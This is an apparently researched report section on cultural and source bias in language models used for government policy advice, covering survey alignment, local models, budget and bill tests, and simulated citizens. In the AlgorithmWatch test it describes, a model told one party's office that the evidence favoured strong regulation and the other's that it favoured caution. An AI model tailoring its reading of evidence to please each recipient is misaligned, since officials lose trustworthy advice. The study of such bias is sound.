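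How closely a model's answers match a country's values also depends on how the prompt mentions the country. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models and scored the gap between each answer and the spread of answers in the country, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's gap was about 0.34 when the prompt named no country, and it hardly changed when the prompt said that the user came from the country. It fell to 0.31 when the model had to answer as though it came from there, and to 0.27 when it had to predict how someone from there would answer. The prompts ranked in the same order for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, but the wording made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An official in Jordan would therefore do better to ask how people in Jordan would answer than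 to mention that she works there.

Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable. If 70% of people in a country say yes and 30% say no, a model that gives the single answer "yes" still scores 0.30. But the uneven gains suggest that the models also lack knowledge, since they improved most on religion and did poorly on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions, relative to other countries, and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. This weakness matters for the justice ministry's brief on religious marriages, because a registration scheme depends on couples trusting the registry.

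Cultural prompting also had mixed results on another questionnaire. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries on Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Cultural prompting reduced GPT-5's total distance from the six countries from 1,174 to 1,006 but increased Llama 3.1's from 699 to 962. Across all the models, it moved answers closer to India, Japan, China and the United States, and further from Iran and France.

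Eriksson and colleagues found that even when they named each society, the models' estimates varied between societies by less than half as much as people's ratings. For a typical scenario, the estimates also correlated only weakly with the ratings across societies, at between 0.23 and 0.33. The estimates were much better for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more openly about what different cultures consider vulgar. If that explanation is right, cultural prompting will work best for differences that people already discuss widely, which a ministry is least likely to overlook.

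### Asking in the local language

Most people who write in Urdu live under Pakistani or Indian institutions, so a question in Urdu might lead a model to draw on their assumptions without further instruction. Many officials would use the local language anyway. The difficulty is that languages cross borders, as Urdu does, and most countries have several.

In the most encouraging recent result, Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test in 16 societies with the survey's own translations and found that local-language prompts removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation between societies, depending on the model. Accuracy improved less, with errors falling by 0.02 to 0.11 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. When the researchers combined four societies with four languages, the extra variation matched the real differences better in two models but not in the other two. People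 in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but no model reproduced that difference, whether the prompt was in Arabic or English.

Other studies found even less benefit from switching to the local language. When Wedgwood and colleagues did this without naming a country, three of their four models gave answers slightly further from those of people interviewed in that language. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested ten models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) and found that naming a cultural perspective helped more than changing the language. Doing both was no better than naming the perspective in English. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), the prompt language generally made no significant difference to the values in models' responses. However, *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025)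 reports that matching the language usually helped.

Average effects may be small partly because shifts on different subjects cancel out. *Clash of Languages* (2026) examined 14 political topics in 16 languages and found that the point a model treats as neutral shifts with the language, but in no consistent direction. Two languages that produce different positions on one topic can produce similar or reversed positions on another. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) likewise found that a model's moral judgements vary with the language and match known cultural patterns only partly.

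These shifts can affect advice. According to *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models given the same information in English instead of Chinese judged a friend's depression to be more severe and recommended a therapist more often. Human studies have found a similar difference, so the models may be reproducing a real difference between the two languages. But a ministry that asked for a mental health brief in both languages could receive different recommendations, and would need to know that the language caused the difference.

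The language of a question also affects how well a model answers questions about a culture. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) found that models generally did better on culture-specific questions in Chinese and French than on English translations of them. For most other languages, models did as well or better on the English translations. Asking in the local language is therefore a poor way to correct a model's values, though an official may still need that language to find what local people have written, as with the Urdu and Arabic sources for the marriage brief.

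### Nationally and regionally trained models

A government can also train its own model or adapt an existing one, which lets it choose the text, examples and raters. Unlike prompting, this addresses the source of the bias. Kazemi and colleagues found that a language's share of the world's websites accounted for 44% of the variance in how well GPT-4o reproduced national survey answers, so adding local text should help. Developers can also remove text. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek removed material reflecting specifically American views from DeepSeek-V2's training data, and that the model then did worse on tests of alignment with the United States.

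The best evidence for local models concerns knowledge. In *The Masked Advantage*, models from the United Arab Emirates clearly benefited from being asked cultural questions in Arabic, although models on average did slightly worse in Arabic than in English. Chinese models had a similar advantage in Chinese, and French models had a smaller one in French. On values, *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* found that American and Chinese models reflect the values of the countries where they were made.

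Direct comparisons with global models are less favourable to local models. Wedgwood and colleagues tested three local models on predicting how people in their home regions would answer. Jais, which specialises in Arabic, moved 0.022 further from the answers of people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, while the four global models moved between 0.036 and 0.121 closer. Airavata, built for Hindi, moved 0.031 closer to Indian answers, about as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 but a third as much as GPT-5.4. Russia's YandexGPT was slightly better than GPT-5.4 at answering as a Russian, but much worse at predicting what Russians would say.

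Size accounts for some of this. The tested versions of Jais and YandexGPT have 8 billion parameters, while Qwen3 has 235 billion, so a local model as large as Qwen3 might do better. But size cannot explain every poor result. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) found that Typhoon, a Thai model, did worse on questions in Thai than Chinese and South Korean models of about the same size. GPT-4o matched or beat the larger national models in that study.

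Training a model for a region also did not reliably move it towards that region on the culture map. The three versions of China's Qwen that Nguyen and Ahmad tested were all on the self-expression side. They could not place AceGPT, which was adapted for Arabic, because it refused to answer the question on national pride. But they asked every question in English, which is hardly a fair test of a model meant for Arabic speakers.

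Training a model on local raters' preferences may not teach it local values. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, studied why users preferred one answer to another in conversations about values and controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Tuning a model on such preferences would mostly teach it to be helpful, whatever country the raters came from. Yao and colleagues suggest asking people directly which values should guide an answer, and in what order.

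*Buy versus Build an LLM* argues that a locally developed model can respect religious beliefs, taboos and regional differences in law that a global one might miss. It also describes a legal chatbot that New York City built for over $600,000 and shut down because its advice was unreliable. A government may have good reasons to want its own model, such as commercial models' poor support for its language. But developing a model locally guarantees little protection against cultural bias. It may even create a new problem for minorities, because whoever selects the training text could leave out their writing.

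### Objections to the measurements

All these comparisons depend on a model's survey answers reflecting something stable. Khan and colleagues tested this by reversing the order of the answer options, or by asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. Nguyen and Ahmad varied only the tone of the instruction, from neutral to friendly to combative. This hardly moved Qwen2.5-3B on the culture map, but it moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units, nearly three times the average improvement that cultural prompting gave GPT-4o.

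They express the problem as a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across wordings) / spread between models

Suppose a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 across runs and 0.6 across wordings, and the standard deviation of the average answers from different models is 0.8. The ratio is then (0.3 + 0.6)/0.8, or about 1.1. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models, which happened in 42% of the cases that could be scored. Some models were unstable on the most contested subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, and Llama 3.1 8B always refused to answer on homosexuality and abortion. Such refusals are hard to avoid, since the questions that best separate cultures are also the ones developers train models to treat with caution.

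However, the ratio measures only whether models can be told apart from each other, not from a country. If every model gave nearly the same answer, the ratio would be high even if they were all far from Jordan. The general lean towards self-expression is still credible despite these objections, because it recurs across models, research teams and wordings. The models' exact positions are not reliable, so an official choosing between two models should not prefer one because it appears half a unit closer to her country.

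A national average can also hide a minority like the one in the marriage brief. Suppose nine tenths of a population have a horizontal coordinate of 1.0 and the other tenth have −2.0, giving a national average of 0.7. A model at 0.7 would have no measured bias on that axis, though it would be 0.3 from the majority and 2.7 from the minority. Such divisions are common. Yao and colleagues collected values and judgements from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On one standard questionnaire, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, almost as large as the 0.354 between cultures. Specifying a person's demographic group in the prompt did not solve the problem. In Singapore, the models' answers were closer to those of the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities than to those of smaller groups such as Eurasians.

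For government, the most important objection is that a model's survey answers may be a poor guide to its advice. Even people's own survey answers are a poor guide to their judgements in particular cases. Yao and colleagues asked participants to rank the values that mattered in specific situations, and found that their questionnaire answers predicted which of two values ranked higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also varied by subject: participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law, rights and social justice, but gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity on personal life choices. The marriage brief concerns both subjects, so an official could not use a single score for a country's values to decide which of these two values should prevail.

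People can also reach the same conclusion for different reasons. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first believed information should be accurate and the second believed falsehoods threaten public order, reasons that could lead to quite different laws.

Tao and colleagues caution against generalising from survey answers to everyday use, and Eren and Cook say that a shorter distance on the map does not necessarily mean better policy analysis. None of the map's ten questions mentions marriage, so a model could match a country's position exactly and still omit the retrospective recognition of religious marriages from the brief.

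## Tests of models on policy questions

A survey can show which values a model expresses when asked about values, but ministers ask for other things, such as a choice between options, a budget, the case for a bill or a summary of consultation responses. Some researchers have given models tasks like these and compared the results with an outside standard, such as local experts' rankings, a country's actual spending or a government's published reasons. Each standard assumes something about what good advice is, and that assumption deserves as much scrutiny as the score. Other researchers used no outside standard and instead changed a detail of a request, such as the organisation behind an argument, to check whether the answer changed.

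These tests mostly concern ordinary social and economic policy. The cases closest to the brief on religious marriages are a Romanian bill to fund a religious institution and a Chinese study of families who care for disabled older relatives. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, so the exact scores are a poor guide to the models officials use in late 2026. The same kinds of error may persist in newer models, and at least one has already appeared in GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.

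### Choosing between options for homeless people

In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on homelessness policy in Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana. They wrote one scenario about Barcelona by hand, with expert advice. GPT-4.1 generated the others, 40 for each city and ten that named no city, and the researchers and experts checked them for realism. Every scenario describes a dilemma for a non-profit organisation and offers four policies. In one, Barcelona has 24 million euros of European money to spend on housing. The organisation can recommend 92 small homes made from shipping containers, permanent flats in neighbouring towns, 600 rent vouchers with job coaching, or a residents' land trust with cooperative apartments and urban farms.

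GPT-4.1 chose a policy in each scenario and also ranked all four. Two experts from each city except Macau ranked the policies in ten of their city's scenarios. To compare full rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of items and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order. Four policies make six pairs, so

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

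If an expert ranks four policies A, B, C, D and the model ranks them B, A, D, C, the two rankings differ on the order of A and B and of C and D, but match on the other four pairs. Tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0.

| City | Same first choice: model and experts | Same first choice: the two experts | Tau: model and experts | Tau: the two experts |
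|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.17 |

GPT-4.1 matched the experts' first choices clearly more often than the 25% expected from picking a policy at random, and at least as often as the experts matched each other. But the experts' agreement with each other is a low standard. In South Bend, they shared a first choice in only two of ten scenarios, slightly fewer than expected by chance. In Johannesburg, comparing only first choices hides that the experts' full rankings were much closer to each other's than to the model's. When local experts disagree this much, an adviser would probably be most useful if it explained why, but a test that makes the model pick one policy cannot show whether it would.

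GPT-4.1 agreed with the South Bend expert on six of the ten general scenarios, with the Barcelona expert on four and with the Johannesburg expert on two. Le Coz and colleagues suggest that American writing may dominate the training text. They are right to treat this as a hypothesis, because the differences could be due to chance. If the model's true rate of agreement with each expert were 40%, ten scenarios would still produce six or more matches about one time in six, and two or fewer about as often. With one expert per city, the differences might also reflect three people's views of social policy more than where they live.

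GPT-4.1 and the experts tended to choose different kinds of policy. Le Coz and colleagues labelled each policy with the human capabilities it would restore, using the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of what people need for a life with dignity. The experts' first choices more often served practical reason (for instance, through skills training or a share in decisions) and affiliation (through peer support or community integration). GPT-4.1 tended to choose policies that served life, health and physical safety. For people living in their cars in South Bend, it chose a monitored car park, while the expert chose grants to move them into stable rooms. The experts also took more account of local reasons for exclusion, such as ethnicity in South Africa and membership of a religious minority in South Bend.

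A model that regularly puts safety ahead of belonging is close to being culturally biased. In the marriage brief, it might give the poorer spouse's financial protection more weight than her congregation's standing, which some ministers would want and others would not.

One weakness of the test is that GPT-4.1 wrote most of the options it later judged, and wrote them in English. Le Coz and colleagues reply that choosing among fixed policies is a different task from writing them. That is true, but it doesn't address omissions. If GPT-4.1 never generated a policy to house people near their extended families, the experts could not choose it either. The test measures preferences among existing options, but the marriage brief is most likely to go wrong when the options are drawn up.

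Four other models agreed more often with Johannesburg's main expert when the prompt told them to take the city into account, even in scenarios already set there. Naming the place therefore seems to help with policy choices, as it often does with survey answers. Excluding one small model, Granite 3.1 8B, any two models made the same first choice in roughly 70% to 80% of scenarios, and they justified their choices in similar language. An official who consults a second model will therefore often get the same advice.

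Le Coz and colleagues also tried to find out whose policies would work better, using an existing simulation of Barcelona. In it, 80 people spend two months choosing, hour by hour, among actions such as begging, sleeping on the street or going to a reception centre. A table sets how much each of 11 actions satisfies each of 14 needs. DeepSeek-R1 read each policy and adjusted a few of the table's numbers, typically by 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers compared policies for three scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert had made different choices, and GPT-4.1's policies did slightly better overall. In one scenario, average satisfaction of the need for belonging, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 under GPT-4.1's policy and fell by 0.036 under the expert's.

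This is weak evidence that the model's policies are better, because the simulation used only DeepSeek-R1's translation of the policies into a few numbers. A different translation of "peer support" could have changed which policies did best. The table also barely represents belonging, since none of the 11 actions contributes to the need for family, and DeepSeek-R1's instructions limited any change to a zero entry to 0.02. A policy that reunited people with their relatives could therefore have had little effect in the simulation, however well it worked in Barcelona.

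Scenarios also cannot show how a model treats real people's records. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, used questionnaires from people who had sought help with homelessness in St. Louis. Their study concerns individual cases, not policy advice, but it tests whether a model gives the same answer twice, which matters for both. Models decided which of two households was more vulnerable, and the researchers combined these decisions into a ranking, then repeated the procedure. The two rankings from the same model correlated at between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Correlations with the scores that the city's services use ranged from −0.20 to 0.22.

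Critics consider one of the official scores biased against some groups, so a model's low agreement with the scores is not necessarily a fault. Inconsistent answers from the same model on the same case are harder to excuse. But Pokharel and colleagues had to keep the records confidential, so they could use only two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on their own computers. They also tested larger models on a separate task with ten public pairs of households, and these usually made the same choice each time they were given the same pair.

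The larger models were also inconsistent when they had no prediction of who would become homeless again. They favoured the needier household in some pairs and the one with better prospects in others, as untrained people had in an earlier experiment. Whether help should go to those in most need or those who would benefit most is a question of values. If a policy brief switched between these principles from one option to the next, a minister would find the switch hard to spot.

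### Dividing a social budget

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) gave models more freedom. In April 2026 they had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 each divide a social budget for Spain and one for Germany, six times per country, producing 48 budgets. They gave the models the total budget and a description of the country's main problems, and the models assigned a percentage to each of 72 budget lines in twelve areas. The researchers compared the results with approximate figures for European social spending from the OECD and the EU's statistics office.

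On average, the models gave pensions and services for older people 15.3% of the Spanish budget and 14.1% of the German one, compared with a reference of 40% to 45%. Claude came closest, with 25.6% for Spain, and GPT-4o was furthest, with 7.9%. The models gave housing and employment far more than the reference. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment are prominent, rather than the actual accounts.

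That is plausible, but the way they asked the question may explain part of the gap. The table adds a column showing what each area would receive if a model gave all 72 lines the same amount. The reference column uses the middle of each range.

| Area | Number of lines | Share if all lines were equal | Average of the four models | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 5 | 6.9% | 15.3% | 42.5% |
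| Health | 11 | 15.3% | 18.6% | 27.5% |
| Children and family | 6 | 8.3% | 5.9% | 9% |
| Employment | 7 | 9.7% | 11.2% | 5.5% |
| Housing | 7 | 9.7% | 8.7% | 2% |

The models' figures for housing and employment are close to an equal division, and so is GPT-4o's figure for pensions. The prompts may have pushed the models in the same direction. The Spanish prompt mentioned a housing crisis and youth unemployment of about 28%, and the German one mentioned housing shortages in large cities. This can help explain the generous housing budgets. The prompts hardly explain the small pension budgets, because both also mentioned an ageing population, and the Spanish one mentioned an underfunded long-term care system.

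The categories also differ, because the models had to allocate money to education, justice, the environment and community life, which the reference figures do not list separately. The five areas in the table make up about 60% of the models' budgets and 86.5% of the reference. As a share of those five areas alone, pensions receive about 26% in the models' budgets and 49% in the reference. This reduces the gap from nearly threefold to a little under twofold, which is still large.

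Whether current spending is a fair standard depends on what the minister has asked for. People who have paid contributions for decades have a claim to their pensions, and a cut from 42.5% to 15.3% of a Spanish budget of $390 billion would remove about $106 billion a year. A proposal that makes this cut without comment is not usable advice. But current spending also reflects past neglect and the voting strength of older people, and a model that only reproduced it would be useless to a minister who wanted change. A fairer test would give the model the existing budget, ask what to change and judge its reasons. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán propose adding real spending data to the prompt in future work.

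The models may well neglect minorities, but the budget figures do not establish this. Migration and integration received 2.1% of the Spanish budget and 3.5% of the German one, and the lines for integrating ethnic minorities and caring for unaccompanied children did not exceed 1%. The researchers see this as under-representation. However, the average share across the 72 lines is only 1.4%, and the study gives no figure for what either country spends on these purposes.

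GPT-4o and DeepSeek each proposed almost the same budget for Spain as for Germany. Claude gave pensions the largest share in Spain and health the largest in Germany. Grok gave migration 3.4% in Spain and 4.8% in Germany, where the prompt had mentioned more than two million refugees. It would be worrying if an adviser on culturally sensitive policy did not respond to differences between countries. But Spain and Germany divide their social spending in broadly similar ways, so comparing two less similar countries would be more revealing.

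Claude, an American model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, produced the most similar budgets, with a correlation of 0.99 for Spain and 0.97 for Germany. This is further evidence that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its advice. The high correlations show that the same lines tended to be large or small in both budgets, but the amounts still differed. Claude gave Spanish pensions nine percentage points more than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek's proposals for Spanish health spending ranged from 7% to 24% between runs, so an official who asked only once could have received either figure.

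### Explaining a bill and recommending a reform

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* tested whether models could write the official memorandum that sets out the purpose of a Romanian bill. Six models received the contents of 15 bills and each wrote five memoranda per bill, for a total of 450. Another model scored how closely each memorandum matched the official one, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 4.6, and three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.00.

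Scores were highest, at 4.53 on average, for bills that followed a familiar template, such as those that put a European directive into national law. The bill to fund a religious institution averaged 3.93. On bills like this one, the models gave plausible general reasons instead of the sponsors' actual ones. Across the set, Claude Haiku 4.5 generally found the right types of argument but was less reliable on specifics, inventing article numbers and getting dates wrong. The paper calls this a "competence trap", because a document with the right structure and vocabulary gives a busy reader little reason to check it.

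The judging model never gave less than 3 out of 5, so a score of 3.93 is less favourable than it may look, and the difference of 0.6 between the two kinds of bill covers almost a third of the range it used. It also tended to give longer documents higher scores. The three leading models wrote roughly twice as much as the others or more, so length may explain some of their advantage. The test also included only one religious bill.

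For ministers, the use of official memoranda as the standard is a bigger problem. A memorandum gives the reasons that a bill's sponsors were willing to publish. If a model had pointed out that the bill favoured one faith over others, its text would have differed more from the official one and might have lost marks, even though a minister would need to know this. The test measures how well models predict official reasoning, which is much more useful to someone drafting a memorandum than to someone deciding whether to support the bill.

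In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) removed the recommendations from ten papers in a Chinese journal on social security and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write new ones from the remaining text. Three experts ranked both models' recommendations and the originals without knowing who or what had written them. DeepSeek-R1's recommendations ranked first for nine of the ten papers, and GPT-4o's ranked last for nine.

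On social insurance for delivery riders, DeepSeek-R1 gave specific figures, while the human authors mostly offered principles. Its proposals included lower pension contributions for riders who earned less than 60% of the local average wage, fines of two to three times the unpaid amount for platforms that evaded contributions, and priority for school places and public housing for people with a good contribution record. The experts credited these proposals with being specific and systematic, but found them costlier, riskier and harder to carry out than the human authors' proposals.

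The human authors ranked first on only one paper, about families who care for disabled older people. They treated the family as the unit of policy and proposed paid care leave, respite services, payments to caregivers and different help at each stage of a disability. GPT-4o, which ranked last, suggested wider subsidies, community care and the promotion of filial piety, children's traditional duty to their parents. Ke and colleagues object that it invoked Chinese tradition without turning it into any workable institution. References to tradition are easy to count, so a test of cultural fit could reward them even when the advice is not workable. In the marriage brief, a model could mention respect for religious custom under every option and still offer nothing that a separated wife or her congregation could use.

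DeepSeek-R1's success may show the value of local training, as Ke and colleagues think, but it may also be because DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and GPT-4o is not. A comparison with an American reasoning model would have distinguished between these explanations. The human authors may also have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to condense their paragraphs into bullet points, the format the models had used. Other experts checked that the meaning was unchanged, but condensing a text removes detail, and the judges liked DeepSeek-R1's proposals for their detail.

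### Sorting documents into themes

*AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes a study of an early step in policy advice, working out what the evidence is about. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, of the University of Cambridge, compared four ways of doing this with 63 United Nations documents on artificial intelligence. In the first, five experts read the documents by hand. In the second, a statistical program looked for words that tend to occur together and produced 14 rough topics, with no quotations to support them. In the third, analysts guided a customised version of GPT-4 through a written procedure. The model attached 713 labels to passages, and the researchers grouped the labels into 12 themes. In the fourth, a script sent every document to a GPT model, which returned 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes.

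All four methods found the same broad subjects, including human rights, security and international cooperation. The experts also noticed what the texts implied or took for granted, while the models missed important context. The automated method produced 57 themes, which were too many to use, so the researchers reduced them to nine in two further rounds, using criteria they wrote themselves. They argue that whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist.

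Suppose a model is summarising responses to a consultation on religious marriages. It labels some responses "pension claims of unregistered wives", others "inheritance after a family ceremony" and a few "Roma couples refused joint tenancies". A rule that merges themes about money and property would put all three under "financial protection". The summary would be accurate but would no longer mention the Roma couples.

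The study covers English documents on one subject. The 2024 GPT-4 model had trouble with very long texts, which newer models handle better. Turobov and Coyle expect the trade-offs to remain as models improve, because people will still have to decide who should write the criteria and who should be accountable for the themes that reach a minister.

### Changing the reader or the source

A swap test asks the same question with one detail changed, such as the audience or the source, to see whether the answer changes. It needs no agreed standard of good advice, so it is especially useful in culturally sensitive domains. Marsh reports several such tests by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Germany and Switzerland. In one, a policy analyst asked a model to answer two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD and one from the office of Friedrich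 Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both offices said they wanted to be evidence-based and asked which position the evidence most strongly supported. The model told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and Merz's that it favoured caution, with medium confidence each time.

The test varied more than the recipient's party. Esken's email also expressed support for strong regulation, Merz's expressed worry about its costs, and the prompt asked for the most helpful reply to each recipient. The model may have responded to these opinions and not to the parties at all. The test is still realistic, because ministers' offices do state their opinions. A model can reasonably help each side make its case, but the same evidence cannot support each position more strongly than the other.

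Another test changed only the stated source of an argument. The model rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power in Switzerland at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at the university ETH Zurich. The rating fell to 0.58 when the prompt named the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. According to the model's explanation, such a stance from this organisation was "highly implausible". Many people would instead find an argument more convincing if an opponent had accepted it. Marsh stresses that these were small trials and that similar changes sometimes had no effect.

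Michele Loi, who worked on these tests, describes their weaknesses in more detail in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026). He ran 26 trials on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and in eight of them the ratings did not change. Each trial normally presented seven versions of an argument in one conversation, so earlier ratings could influence later ones. Attributing an argument to a politician also raised some ratings and lowered others. The rating of an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing fell from 0.65 to 0.60 when the prompt attributed it to Esken, whose party usually favours public investment. But the rating of an argument for reforming the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a liberal known for fiscal restraint, because his apparent change of mind made the argument more credible.

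Loi then registered a larger study in advance, which produced 2,976 usable ratings, each from a separate request. He paired each source with texts on opposite sides of a question. For example, GPT-6 Sol rated two arguments about AI policy, each attributed in some requests to CODEPINK, an American anti-war group, and in others to the College Republicans.

| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
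|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The Republicans lead by 0.28 on national security and trail by 0.02 on civil rights, so the effect of the name depends on the argument it is attached to. If the model rated the Republicans higher regardless of the argument, they would lead by a similar margin in both rows, and a difference in the quality of the texts would move both sources' ratings together. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 all showed differences of this kind above 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison. The older GPT-4o did not exceed that level for any pair, so newer models have not clearly improved in this respect. The study had no version without a source, so it cannot show whether CODEPINK lost credibility or the Republicans gained it.

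Nationality can have a similar effect. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 topics, under ten descriptions of the author. Average agreement was above 90% when no source was named. All four models agreed less when the statements were attributed to "a person from China". The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6 percentage points overall and 24 points on international politics. On that topic, o3-mini's agreement fell by less than 3 points. DeepSeek rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China, on the grounds that such a person should support the One-China principle.

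Loi suspects that these models were reacting to an unexpected opinion and not to Chinese people as such. The Taiwan example fits this explanation. But only three of the 24 topics were about international politics, so about half of DeepSeek's overall fall must have come from the other 21. For many of those, it is less clear what opinion a Chinese person would be expected to hold.

Consultation responses usually name the respondent and their organisation, so a model's view of the source could affect the marriage brief. For example, if a conservative religious council argues that couples should have to register a civil marriage first, a model might treat this as out of character, rate the argument as weak and leave it out. The minister would then lose the best evidence that religious opinion is divided. Neither Loi's registered study nor Germani and Spitale's study tested religious organisations,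 but an official could check for this effect with a real response in a few minutes.

Prestige has a smaller effect. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) challenged models' first answers with a two-sentence argument, attributed either to an anonymous source or to an expert. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed 4 to 6 percentage points more of their answers when the source was called an expert. When the researchers added that the expert might be wrong, Claude Sonnet 4's reversal rate fell from 7.8% to 1.4%. If a ministry gives a model submissions from a professor and a refuge worker, the professor's status could have a similarly small effect, and a short warning might remove most of it.

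*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels biased people's judgements of faulty arguments more than models' judgements. A model should still sometimes consider the source. Loi points out that when nobody can check a claim directly, it matters who makes it and what they risk by doing so. A refuge's account of how many of its residents had unregistered marriages deserves more weight than an anonymous comment. He objects that the models combined separate questions into one score: whether the organisation would really have made the argument, how far to trust the organisation, and whether the argument is good. An official can separate these questions by having the model assess the arguments with the names removed, then asking it about the sources.

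## Simulated citizens as evidence for policy

An official can use a model to predict what people would say about a policy, as well as to assess what they have said in a consultation. Simulated citizens are model-generated personas whose answers stand in for those of real people. Agencies and researchers use them to forecast how the public will react to a policy, a form or an announcement. For the brief on religious marriages, the justice ministry could put its options to a simulated separated wife, Roma couple and religious scholar in one afternoon, before speaking to any real people.

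### From a profile to a forecast

A researcher writes a profile for each persona. The profile may contain only an age, a sex and a city, or it may contain a long record of one real person's opinions. A language model then answers questions as that persona, and the researcher adds up the answers as though they came from a survey. The simulation of homeless people in Barcelona had its personas choose actions hour by hour, but most of these tools only ask personas questions.

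In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) built an unusually detailed persona for each of 1,271 people who had answered a 2025 survey of the Baltimore area. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's demographic details and answers to 258 questions, then had the personas answer 22 questions that were new to the 2026 survey. The researchers registered their predictions in July 2026, before any resident had seen the new questions, so the model could not have learned the real answers in training.

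When 1,161 residents later took the survey, the predictions had ranked the questions by average answer in roughly the right order (a correlation of 0.71). On a scale from 0 to 1, half of the predicted averages were within 0.06 of the real ones. A few were far off. For example, the personas said they walked a few times a week, on average, while the residents said a few times a month. Bafna and colleagues recommend using the method to choose which questions to include in a real survey.

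### Echo and the virtual stakeholders

GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* (September 2026) describes Echo, an app the government's technology agency built to test announcements. An officer pastes in a draft, with any images, and personas representing different kinds of Singaporean respond to it. The developers based the personas on transcripts of real focus groups, so that the reactions would come from opinions Singaporeans had expressed.

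In one trial, the team gave Echo a Budget announcement about spending 2 billion Singapore dollars over three years to co-fund pay rises for lower-paid workers. A small-business owner persona objected to the cost, the regulatory burden and the effect on manpower. A "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change after the three years. Better wording might answer the business owner's objections, but the other persona's question concerns the policy itself.

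GovTech built Echo because focus groups can take months, so an agency cannot test every draft on real people. It cites a British stay-at-home poster from January 2021 as an example of what can go wrong. The poster showed women cleaning and teaching and caring for children, while the only man sat on a sofa, and the government withdrew it within days. GovTech presents the personas' reactions as "hypotheses, not conclusions", and wants them to sharpen focus groups without reducing their number.

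Real transcripts are a better basis for a persona than an age and an ethnic group, but they limit Echo to the people who attended the focus groups and the subjects they discussed. A business owner's remarks about wages give little basis for simulating their views on marriage, and a community that no agency invited to a focus group will have no persona.

RAND used personas to both criticise and revise a draft. A model wrote a strategy for reducing violent crime, and "virtual stakeholders" described in the prompt rated it against their main concerns and suggested changes. The model adopted the suggestions that raised overall satisfaction and repeated the process. RAND found the result more detailed and closer to the evidence than a strategy the model wrote in one attempt. It calls the project a very small pilot and considers such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion.

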